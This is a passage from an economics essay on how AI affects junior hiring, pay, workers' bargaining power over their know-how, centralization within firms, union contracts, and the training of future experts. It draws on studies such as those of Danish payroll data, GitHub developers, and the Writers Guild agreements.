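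Expectations about AI could also have reduced hiring. Junior hiring at the American adopters slowed within months of ChatGPT's release, when few of them could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped filling jobs they expected AI to do soon. AI would then have weakened job seekers' position before anyone installed it, like the airline's unused machine. If Danish firms without AI were just as cautious, comparing them with adopters would miss this part of AI's effect.

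### Why pay has moved less

In the American payroll data, base pay differed little between more and less exposed occupations at any age. Among people who stayed at the same firm, it grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Base pay for young people starting new jobs showed no clear pattern. But base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions and company shares, which are largest in many of the most exposed occupations. Average pay also leaves out people who never got a job, so it can hold steady even when young workers as a group are earning less.

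Humlum and Vestergaard had more complete earnings records and also found almost no change. People who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than comparable nonusers, but they already had this advantage before ChatGPT. Two years after its release, the average effect on earnings was close to zero, and the estimates rule out anything larger than 2 percent in either direction. People who used chatbots every day, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, did no better. Software developers and marketers, who can negotiate their own pay, did no better than teachers, whose pay is set centrally. When asked directly, 97.7 percent of chatbot users said AI had not affected their earnings.

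We can't tell from steady pay whether workers kept their bargaining power. Under the wage formula given earlier, pay stays the same if a chatbot adds as much to the employer's fallback as to the worker's output, and the employer then keeps the whole gain. Pay also stays the same if the chatbot adds nothing to either, but then the employer gains nothing. Most Danish workers said they spent the time they saved on other work, but they may have overestimated that time or used it for tasks that brought in little revenue.

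The Danish study found that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and that those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. AI may have helped them into better-paid work, as Agrawal and colleagues would predict. But people usually change occupation when they can earn more, so AI may have had little to do with the raise. This group was also too small to affect the average.

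*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), an American study, finds much larger effects on pay. It compares firms by how exposed their workforces were to AI just before ChatGPT's release. Starting pay for new positions fell 4.5 percent at exposed firms relative to the least exposed. It fell 6.3 percent for juniors and 5.9 percent for mid-level workers, while senior pay held steady or rose. The decline was largest, about 8 percent, where exposure was greatest.

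If this is right, AI reduced both the number of junior jobs and what they pay. But many of the salaries in the data were estimated by a statistical model from job advertisements, visa paperwork and workers' own reports. Exposed firms also began to fill junior and mid-level positions with less educated people, so some of the measured fall in pay may reflect a change in who took the jobs rather than a cut in anyone's pay. However, Azar and colleagues find similar declines in official wage data. The evidence that AI has lowered starting pay is still weaker than the evidence that it has reduced junior hiring, because the payroll records show no such fall in pay for young recruits.

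### Programmers who produce twice as much

AI has raised measured output most in software development, so that should be a good place to look for higher pay. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews. Among the 564 developers active in at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

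Some of that increase reached everyone at once and may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and put the gain from adopting and using AI at about 46 percent. The changes didn't get smaller, as they would have if developers had just split up their work to meet the target, and the company didn't have to undo a larger share of them. Developers worked about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent, but the extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

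The study doesn't report what happened to pay, but it does show that the company's monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 by April 2026. At that rate, the company is paying the AI company more than $10,000 a year for each developer.

Writing more code also doesn't produce a proportionate increase in gains for anyone to share. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI with similar developers a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of recorded changes by 40 percent. The gain reached 140 percent with agents that work alongside the developer and 180 percent with agents that work alone. Yet developers released only 30 percent more finished versions. App stores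 gained new apps, but people's total use of new apps didn't increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and this human effort, so one is a very poor replacement for the other. In a simple CES function with equal weights on code and human effort, 180 percent more code raises output by only 24 percent, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. The extra code also makes human effort more valuable. A 10 percent increase in human effort would raise output by 4.5 percent before the extra code and by 9.5 percent after it.

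In a competitive market, that should favor people who can judge code over people who can only write it, which fits with fewer jobs for young workers and steady or growing demand for experienced ones. But employers can automate code review too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes per reviewer doubled, and the company responded mainly by giving more of the review to AI. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Experienced developers may therefore have only a short time to use their scarcity to get higher pay.

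### What would measure bargaining power

None of these studies of hiring, pay and output measures bargaining power directly. To measure it, economists would need to know how much revenue workers add to a firm and how much of that revenue they receive, before and after the firm adopts AI. The payroll studies have data on pay but not output, and the studies of programmers have data on output but not pay or revenue.

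The closest evidence is the later paper by Azar and coauthors described earlier, which finds that workers in exposed occupations now change employers less often and respond less to pay when deciding whether to leave. This is evidence about their outside options, but it doesn't show how much their employers keep of the value they create. National figures don't show this either. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that capital's share of American income is still rising, but that trend began long before ChatGPT, and the share would also rise if a few highly profitable firms grew while bargaining everywhere else stayed the same.

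## Who controls workers' know-how once AI has learned it

An employer can gain bargaining power by copying what its workers know, even if the copy makes their jobs easier. The customer-support assistant described earlier copied agents' knowledge and made their work easier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that its developer trained a language model on past chats, including how long each took and whether the agent solved the problem. The training gave more weight to the best agents' chats. Much of what those agents did well is hard to write down, such as knowing when to ask another question before offering a solution, or how to calm an angry customer. The model learned these habits from examples and suggested them to the other agents.

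Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. On a scale where 1 means two texts have the same meaning, the similarity between the strongest and weakest agents' chats rose from 0.55 without the tool to 0.61 with it. For comparison, a strong agent's own chats from before and after the tool scored only 0.67. The weaker agents changed their writing more, so they probably became more like the stronger agents rather than the reverse, although changes in what customers asked about could explain part of the result.

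### What the best agents were paid for it

The best agents got nothing extra for teaching the model. According to an early version of the study, quoted by Gizmodo, "high-skill workers are not compensated for these contributions." If an agent found a better way to fix a common software problem, the company paid that agent the usual hourly wage and bonuses for the chats in which they used it, but could then pass the method on to thousands of other agents. Without data on individual pay, we can't tell whether the best agents later earned less. But they became easier to replace, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work.

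Agents also had reasons to like the tool. Customers were more polite to them and asked to speak to a manager almost 25 percent less often. Among agents in their first six months, the share who left fell from 25 percent to about 15 percent, though managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay. A tool can therefore make a job more pleasant while weakening the bargaining position of the best workers.

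The best agents keep some leverage if the company needs new examples from them. But over time they followed the assistant's suggestions more often, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop working out their own solutions, later versions of the model will have less to learn from. One manager told the economists that some contact centers already ask their best agents to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. This work is probably worth most where products change often, because if a company's product is stable, the model may soon contain most of what the best agents know.

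### A headquarters and two local managers

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) develop a general model of what happens when this kind of knowledge can leave the person who has it. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning. Hayek thought no planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who can't pass it on. They apply the same reasoning to companies.

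The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Either the managers or headquarters can own the cafés, which are tangible assets. Each manager has local knowledge, such as what people in the neighborhood like to eat, and a café is worth nothing to anyone without that knowledge.

The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts effort into the business, and finally they divide what it earns. No contract can fully specify effort or pay for it directly, so people work harder if they expect to claim more of what their effort adds.

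They divide the earnings by a rule called the Shapley value. Imagine that the three join the business one at a time. There are six possible orders, and each person gets the average of what they add when they join. The managers can't do business with each other unless headquarters is there too, so a manager who joins before headquarters adds only what they could earn alone. This happens in three of the six orders. In one order, the manager joins headquarters before the other manager arrives, and in the other two the manager joins last and completes the group. A manager's reward for extra effort is therefore

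1/3 × (what it adds with all three) + 1/6 × (what it adds with headquarters only) + 1/2 × (what it adds alone).

Suppose one manager's extra effort would add 120 if all three work together, 60 if the manager works only with headquarters, and 12 if the manager works alone. A manager who owns the café gets 40 + 10 + 6, or 56. If headquarters owns the café, the manager can't earn anything alone and gets only 40 + 10, or 50.

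Headquarters has the same reason to work hard whether it or the manager owns the café, because ownership doesn't help it without the manager's knowledge. Local ownership therefore gets more effort from managers and no less from headquarters. In this small model, as in Hayek's argument, local ownership is more efficient as long as knowledge can't be separated from the person who has it.

### When the knowledge can move

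AI can extract much of this knowledge from sales records, transcripts and sensors. Headquarters can then own the café and the knowledge that makes it valuable, and can run the two cafés together. Whether this is more efficient depends on two numbers. The gain from coordination, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort adds more value when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. The manager's autonomy, α, is the fraction of that effort's value the manager could realize without headquarters.

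Central ownership multiplies the middle term of the manager's reward by λ and removes the last term. It gives managers a stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α.

In the example, α is 12/60, or 0.2, so λ has to exceed 1.6. The table assumes that λ is 2.

| Who owns what | From all three together | From manager and headquarters | From manager alone | Manager's reward for extra effort |
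|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager owns the café and has the knowledge | 40 | 10 | 6 | 56 |
| Headquarters owns the café, manager has the knowledge | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Headquarters owns both | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

If λ were 1.4, the last reward would be 54, and managers would work harder as owners of their cafés. Central ownership could still be more efficient, because it also gives headquarters more reason to invest. The condition is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for central ownership to be more efficient.

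When headquarters owns both the café and a copy of the manager's know-how, the manager gains more from extra effort than before but has no fallback. A manager who owned the café could keep running it alone after falling out with headquarters. Without ownership, the manager would leave with nothing and headquarters would keep both.

*The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) shows how much this can matter for income. In its example, a wholesaler needs a retailer's knowledge of local customers, and at first the two split the revenue equally. Digital tools then give the wholesaler the same knowledge, so the wholesaler can hire the retailer for just enough to cover the cost of the retailer's effort. The next table multiplies the paper's numbers by 32 to avoid fractions.

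| | Retailer has the knowledge | Wholesaler has it too |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 8 | 16 |
| Paid to the retailer | 4 | 4 |
| Cost of the retailer's effort | 1 | 4 |
| Retailer's gain | 3 | 0 |
| Wholesaler's gain | 3 | 8 |

The retailer gets the same pay for twice as much effort, and the burden of effort rises faster than effort itself. As a result, the retailer loses everything they gained from the job, while the wholesaler's gain more than doubles. The retailer's income alone would not show this change.

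The outcome would be very different if the wholesaler had to buy the knowledge. The combined gain rises from 6 to 8, so the wholesaler could pay the retailer 4 for it and both would be better off. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that everyone agrees on who will own what, which means managers could insist on such a payment. But a company that already records its employees' chats doesn't need to buy them. Even a fair price would protect only the people who sell first, because the wholesaler would then have the knowledge and wouldn't need to buy it from the next retailer.

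### How much one headquarters can oversee

AI can favor central ownership in a second way, by increasing how much information one decision-maker can handle. Suppose there are N cafés, but headquarters can keep track of only K of them. If all the managers are alike, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed 6.2 if headquarters can handle two cafés, 2.5 if it can handle five, and 1.2 if it can handle all ten. A headquarters that once had to leave most decisions to its managers may therefore benefit from making those decisions itself, even if the gain from coordination hasn't changed. These thresholds are rough because the model assumes that coordinating two cafés multiplies the value of effort by as much as coordinating ten.

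Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local. AI has few examples of rare problems to learn from, and people on the spot may notice things that no sensor records. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect both limits to shrink as AI improves. Laws may also require a human pilot or doctor, and better AI won't remove those requirements by itself, because they depend on what voters and governments want.

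### Larger firms and fewer local decisions

Companies were centralizing decisions long before language models. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," the company's co-founder said. In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite, and managers there came to decide which products each store would stock.

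Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to the growth of large firms. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of sales in the 1970s and have more than 40 percent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. Across American private industry, the share of the four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown more than others, mostly in sales rather than number of employees.

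These trends fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. Small family shops' share of retail sales fell from 70 percent in 1948 to 39 percent in 1997, according to figures that Brynjolfsson and Benzell cite. Few retailers had computers in the first decades of that period, so something else must have started the decline. Most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains opening stores in more places, and a new chain store doesn't always leave a town with fewer employers.

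In some towns it did. Walmart sold $10 million of goods in its first full year in Independence, Iowa, but the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million, so Walmart must have taken most of its sales from other local shops. A dozen of those shops closed over the next four years. Their owners had made their own decisions, and any who then went to work at Walmart had much less say. This shows how centralization can shift control, though it doesn't separate the effect of Walmart's information systems from that of its size and low prices.

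A firm's size is also a poor measure of where decisions are made inside it, since a large company can leave many decisions to its local managers. A better test would be whether companies move decisions to headquarters after they adopt AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave that question to future research.

### Know-how that moves the other way

Headquarters has know-how too, and AI could pass it to local managers. Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have found only one of two possible outcomes. In many franchises, headquarters holds the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while the local owner follows a manual. An independent restaurant with good AI could forecast demand and manage its stock as well as a chain does, so its owner might not need the chain.

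In the model, this is an increase in α. If AI lets the café manager realize 60 percent of the value of their effort on their own, up from 20 percent, the threshold for λ rises from 1.6 to 2.8. Local ownership then gives managers the stronger incentive even if λ is 2. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also mention this possibility, but they expect central control to win wherever decisions in one place strongly affect results in another.

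Goldfarb has some evidence that AI lets individuals do what used to take an organization. In one experiment, people working alone with AI did as well on an innovation problem as teams without it. There is also suggestive evidence that Shopify, whose software lets small sellers run online stores, helped more people from underrepresented groups start businesses. Generative AI has also spread quickly, with about 40 percent of American adults under 65 having used it by late 2024. Goldfarb sees no reason why more powerful AI should be limited to headquarters.

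This is a good argument against treating centralization as inevitable, but it works better for people who can run a business than for those who depend on one employer. A support agent who has learned to solve problems with one company's software can't easily set up alone, because the company's customers go to the company for help. Sellers on an online marketplace choose their own products and prices, but they may still depend on the marketplace for customers, as Uber's drivers depend on Uber. Goldfarb also says that AI companies' power will be limited only if several compete. If they do, local businesses could cheaply rent the advantages that headquarters used to have, but if one company wins, it may just take the place of headquarters.

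### Recording office work at Meta

A dispute at Meta, the owner of Facebook, shows that employees may object when a company records their know-how directly. In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its American employees' computers to record their work (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). Meta wanted to build AI agents that can use computers, and said that "our models need real examples of how people actually use them."

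More than 1,500 people signed a worker petition against the program. By June, Meta had told staff they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Meta suspended the program in September, after an internal leak exposed some of the collected information across the company (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). We can't tell whether the protests would have stopped the program without the leak.

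In *Training Your Replacement One Keystroke at a Time*, labor law professor Valerio De Stefano objects to such training on grounds of pay as well as privacy. He calls it a hidden form of wage theft, because employees would train the AI just by doing their ordinary work. Even if employers already own what their staff produce in working hours, a wage for writing a report normally buys only the report. It doesn't obviously buy a machine that can write the next thousand, particularly if the employee agreed to the wage before anyone knew such a machine was possible.

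Privacy law may do little to give workers control over their know-how. In Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, Li Andersson, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, points out that Meta mainly wants to pool its employees' work to train its systems, rather than to learn how individuals behave. A company that removed every name from recordings of its employees' work could protect their privacy and still train AI to do their jobs. It could also sell the resulting agents to other employers, which would reduce the outside options of people who had never worked for it.

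Workers elsewhere may find it harder to resist. Meta's engineers have skills that other technology companies want, which gives them some leverage when they complain. Support agents at a subcontractor in the Philippines have much less, because their employer can replace them within weeks.

### What Hollywood's writers won

Screenwriters have gone further than most workers in limiting AI by contract. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, first proposed that studios shouldn't use AI to write or rewrite scripts. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology instead, according to VICE's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*. The writers got a better offer only after striking for almost five months in 2023.

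Under the contract that ended the Hollywood writers' strike, AI doesn't count as a writer, and an AI-generated script can't reduce a writer's credit. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't force them to, and it must tell them if any material it gives them came from AI. Loeb & Loeb's *AI Related Terms of Hollywood Writer's Strike Settlement* (2023) lists these terms. Written By, the guild's magazine, reports that a studio also can't pay the lower fee for a rewrite when it asks someone to work on an AI draft.

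Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original script and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the contract, it could have AI write a poor first draft and pay a writer $40,000 to make it usable. The contract requires it to pay that writer the full $100,000. As long as the studio needs a person to finish the script, this keeps AI from raising the studio's fallback, f, in the earlier wage formula. The contract therefore protects writers' bargaining power while still letting them use AI to save time.

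The contract did much less about training. LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* reports that in 2023 the guild only reserved the right to argue that using scripts to train AI was already prohibited. The next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps the earlier terms and adds two rights. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, a company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates material. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers.

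Neither right lets the guild refuse a license or guarantees writers any money. They could still be useful, because the guild can't ask for a share of a deal it doesn't know about. Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) reports that members approved the contract with 90.4 percent of the vote. The result is weak evidence of what they thought of the AI terms, since the negotiations were mainly about the guild's health fund, which will receive at least $321 million in additional contributions.

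The effect of the 2023 terms is also hard to measure. They protect the fee for each script but not the number of scripts that studios order, and the guild says that the industry has contracted and writers have fewer jobs. The terms bind only companies that have signed the contract, so a new company could produce films from AI scripts without paying a guild writer. If audiences accepted those films, the signatories would have to compete with them, and the guild would find it harder to keep the same terms in 2030.

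### Board seats and the right to be consulted

Most workers have no union with the power of the writers' guild. In some European countries, the law also gives employees a voice through seats on company boards or through works councils, which the staff of a workplace elect to represent them.

Economists have found that giving workers board seats does little for their pay. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) examines a 1994 German reform. New stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees no longer had to give workers a third of their board seats, but slightly older ones still did. The seats had no effect on wages or labor's share of income. They didn't discourage investment, and may even have increased it. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer) reports that worker representation on company boards, which Finland introduced in 1991, brought at most small improvements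 in pay and job quality. A later Finnish law on representation within the workplace had similarly limited effects.

These results suggest that a minority of board seats gives workers information and some influence, but little power to claim a larger share. Shareholders' representatives can outvote a third of the board. A right to block a specific decision may be worth more. German employers, for example, need the works council's agreement before they introduce technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. A works council could use that right to negotiate over a system like Meta's before the system recorded anything. The studies of board seats didn't measure the value of such a veto, and most workers outside Germany have nothing like it.

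*Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes giving British workers several of these rights together. Employers would have to disclose how they use AI, and to consult or even negotiate with staff before introducing it. Unions would get new bargaining rights, and workers would get board seats. A levy would pay for benefits that workers kept when they changed employers and could spend on training, legal help or union membership.

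Timing probably matters as much as the form of consultation. Before a company records its best agents, they can refuse to take part, and the company loses something if they do. Once it has trained the model, they can't take the knowledge back, even by resigning. By then the employer's fallback in the wage formula has already risen, and consultation can affect only how the company uses the model.

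### Selling know-how together

A more ambitious idea is to give people a property right in what they know, so that companies would have to pay to train AI on it. Acemoglu and his coauthors include protection for workers' expertise among their proposals for pro-worker AI. Many creative workers want something similar. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 artists, writers and programmers about consent, credit and compensation. Such workers often complain that AI companies trained models on their work without asking, crediting or paying them.

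An individual right might not be worth much. Brynjolfsson and Benzell note that people have little market power if their data are close substitutes for other people's, or if each additional person's data improve the AI less than the last. Suppose a model trained on the chats of 100 support agents would save a company $1 million a year, and leaving out any one agent's chats would reduce the saving by only $1,000. An agent who bargains alone can't get more than $1,000, so 100 agents bargaining separately would get at most $100,000 in total. If they bargain as a group and can withhold all their chats, they can bargain over the whole $1 million.

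Even as a group, the agents have little bargaining power if the company can get similar chats elsewhere. If another call center would sell its records for $300,000, the agents can't charge more than that. To charge more, the group would have to include the other call center's workers, and perhaps those of the whole industry.

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers, creative professionals and others form joint ventures across whole industries to negotiate over the right to train AI on their information. They argue that this would limit the power of a few AI companies and give people a reason to keep producing new information. The best support agents, for example, had little reason to find new solutions that the company would copy without paying them.

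This is also a proposal, and joint ventures that set a common price could violate antitrust law unless governments made an exception. Employees would face another obstacle, because their employer usually owns the records of their work and would collect any license fee. The writers' 2026 contract is a small step toward solving that problem, since it lets the guild ask for part of the fee.

Governments could instead weaken companies' rights over what they have learned. Brynjolfsson and Benzell consider cutting back the patent and trade secret laws that protect proprietary data systems. They cite research suggesting that this would help small businesses and reduce inequality at the very top, but would also lower total output and the pay of people who build and work with AI. Weaker protection would help rival companies more than employees. A support agent wouldn't be paid for teaching the model,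 but competing employers could use similar models, which might help the agent find another job where experience with such a tool is useful.

All these ways of bargaining over know-how depend on AI companies needing to learn from people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe a growing body of knowledge that AI discovers on its own, such as the structure of proteins or signs of fraud that no investigator had noticed. Workers can't withhold this knowledge, because they never had it. They will therefore probably have the most leverage over training data in jobs where people still solve new problems that AI can't, and that leverage is likely to shrink as AI learns to solve those problems without their examples.

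## Whether augmentation lasts, and what follows for political power

An employer that gives its staff an AI assistant this year may replace some of them with an AI agent next year. If most augmentation leads to automation in this way, its effects on pay and bargaining power will be brief. It would then matter more whether people keep their political power once employers and governments no longer need their work.

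### Shifts between helping and taking over

Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations is the longest public record of how people use AI. Its labels provide little evidence about demand for labor, but they can show whether people are handing over more of their work. The table gives the shares for the chat service. Some conversations are classified as neither augmentation nor automation. "Directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task with little discussion, are one kind of automation.

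| Sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) reported in September, in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. But when they labeled the August conversations with an older version of Claude, automation came to 45 percent, which would probably have left augmentation ahead. Anthropic (2026) then found augmentation ahead again, and suggested that new features such as file creation and memory had encouraged people to work through tasks with Claude. Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026.

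Companies that build Claude into their own software use it differently from chat users. In August 2025, 77 percent of their use was automated. Automation still dominated in November, but Anthropic found that its share had fallen sharply by February. Neither the chat figures nor the company figures follow a fixed set of tasks, because programmers were moving their work from chat into automated workflows. Augmentation can therefore hold steady in chat while people delegate more of their work overall.

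The June 2026 report gives a better comparison because it covers similar work done in different products. When people write a blog post or article in Anthropic's chat products, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent built mainly for programming, the median session that produces a blog post has one human prompt. Anthropic also had Claude rate, from 1 to 5, how much it decided for itself. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. A gap of 0.26 points remained when both products ran the same class of model. People who want to delegate may choose Claude Code, but the comparison suggests that switching products can lead people to delegate work they would otherwise have done with the AI's help, even if the AI hasn't improved.

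Appel and colleagues offer two explanations for the rise in delegation in 2025. One is that better models can do more tasks, which would put the people who did those tasks at risk. The other is that users have learned to delegate, in which case employers may pay more to those who adapt best. Both could be true of different people, since a worker who delegates to AI may gain while the person who used to be given that work loses. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a new job. But over a third of all respondents thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 percent chance of losing their job within a year.

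### What keeps people in the work

AI agents at Anthropic do a lot of work but still depend on people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. But agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent. Even nontechnical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

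When human attention is the bottleneck, as when programmers review AI's code, it becomes more valuable, but employers also have more to gain by doing without it. An agent that spends 80 percent of a session waiting for a person could finish in a fifth of the time if it never had to wait.

An employer has reason to keep a human reviewer as long as the mistakes the reviewer catches would cost more than the review. Suppose an AI agent makes a serious mistake in 5 percent of contracts, each mistake costs the firm $1,000, and a lawyer who charges $20 per contract catches 80 percent of them. The lawyer prevents an average of $40 in losses per contract (0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000), which is more than the fee. If a better agent makes mistakes in only 1 percent of contracts, the lawyer prevents only $8 in losses, and the firm stops paying for reviews. This kind of augmentation ends when the AI becomes reliable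 enough, even if the lawyer still catches the same share of mistakes.

Liability can keep the lawyer in the job much longer. If courts made the firm pay $10,000 for each mistake, the review would save $80 per contract even at the lower error rate. A law that requires a qualified person to sign the contract would protect the job no matter how good the agent became. But a reviewer who signs hundreds of contracts a day may have little real control over them, and the employer could probably replace that person easily.

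Many people also expect employers to keep needing their judgment. In Anthropic's survey, workers with at least 15 years of experience thought AI could do about 10 percentage points less of their work than first-year workers did. Respondents most often named judgment and understanding a situation as things AI would never be able to do, and experienced workers were especially likely to name building trust and managing people. These predictions come from people with a stake in the answer, and economists in 2003 were similarly confident that people would still be needed to drive in city traffic. Nearly six in ten respondents also expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their tasks within a year.

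Some work may last because customers want a person to do it. Most parents would rather have a human teacher look after their children, however well software teaches. Drago and Laine accept this in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) but doubt that it will protect many jobs. Parents can hire a teacher only if they have money, and a government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. Demand for human service therefore can't fully replace other work as a source of income.

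### Where the next experts will come from

If people stay employed because of their judgment, they need a way to acquire it. Juniors usually learn it by doing simple work for someone who knows more, and AI is now taking over much of that work.

Employers have always had a reason to avoid paying for general training, since a rival can hire the trained worker. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that firms got around this by charging for the work juniors did. A law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews and recover the cost of training before the associate left. If AI does the reviews, the firm loses that income.

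Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when such careers survive. They compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who can only just outperform AI. If the trained person produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI.

A simplified version shows where e comes from. Suppose a trained lawyer produces 100 a year, an associate works for nothing until a partner has taught them everything, and both discount the future at 10 percent a year. If the partner teaches too quickly, the associate will leave to earn money elsewhere, so an associate with s years of training left must not be able to produce more than 100 × e^(−0.1s) a year. Training that lasts T years is then worth T × 100 × e^(−0.1T) to the partner. Longer training brings more years of free work, but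 the associate has to start with less knowledge and so produces less. The best length for the partner is ten years, with the associate producing 100/e, or 37, a year at the start.

Now suppose clients won't pay for work that AI can match, but pay in full for anything better. If AI alone can produce less than 37, nothing changes, because the associate starts above that level. The next table shows what happens when AI alone can produce more.

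| AI's output alone | Trained lawyer's output | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 or less | 100 | 2.7 or more | 10 years | 368 |
| 50 | 100 | 2.0 | 6.9 years | 347 |
| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 2.2 years | 179 |
| 80 | 150 | 1.9 | 6.3 years | 503 |

If supervising an associate costs the partner 200, the firm stops hiring associates in the third case. But AI doesn't have to end apprenticeships. In the last case, it also helps trained lawyers produce more, so the firm profits more from training than it did originally, even though the ratio is below e. Rayo calls this a race between the two effects in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

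Early signs suggest that juniors are having a harder time getting hired at some firms. At Anthropic, the share of juniors among new technical hires has fallen from 27 to 9 percent. The company also interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude, and its *Working with AI* (2026) describes few layoffs but reduced hiring. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI. One decided it could do without junior analysts because AI let its executives write their own database queries. Augmenting the executives eliminated the jobs in which future executives would have learned to question the results. Interviews with one supplier's customers can't show how common this is, but they are consistent with payroll evidence of fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

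The supply of expertise can shrink even if every novice finds a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices acquire the skill of whichever expert they work with. Suppose an expert with skill 100 has four novices, and automation then reduces the number needed to two. The other two go to an expert with skill 60 who couldn't get novices before. All four novices still have work, and output rises immediately because a second expert is now producing. But the next generation's average skill is 80 instead of 100. Novices would pay to stay with the better expert, but they have no savings, can't borrow against what they might learn, and can offer only labor that the expert no longer needs.

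In Ide's model, new tasks that require people have the opposite effect, because the best experts then take on more novices. A tool that makes novices better at their existing tasks speeds up growth only if it lets experts run more work at once. Automation can also let experts run more work by saving them time, though Ide thinks the early evidence points more toward displacement. The model adds a reason to prefer new tasks, since they may preserve the expertise that gives workers bargaining power.

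The training ladder could be rebuilt in several ways. Apprentices could agree to work for less after their training, governments could lend them money, or universities could train students well enough that, from their first day at work, they add something AI can't. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests having juniors in call centers supervise and correct AI. A new employee might start by taking calls, move on to difficult ones, and later check the quality of AI's answers. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for such a career path. They may decide not to, because a rival can still hire the people they train.

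Today's experts may gain leverage for a while as fewer people train to replace them. Once they retire, a firm that has trained no successors can't easily go back to using people. It would then depend on whoever supplies its AI.

### Why being needed might protect political power

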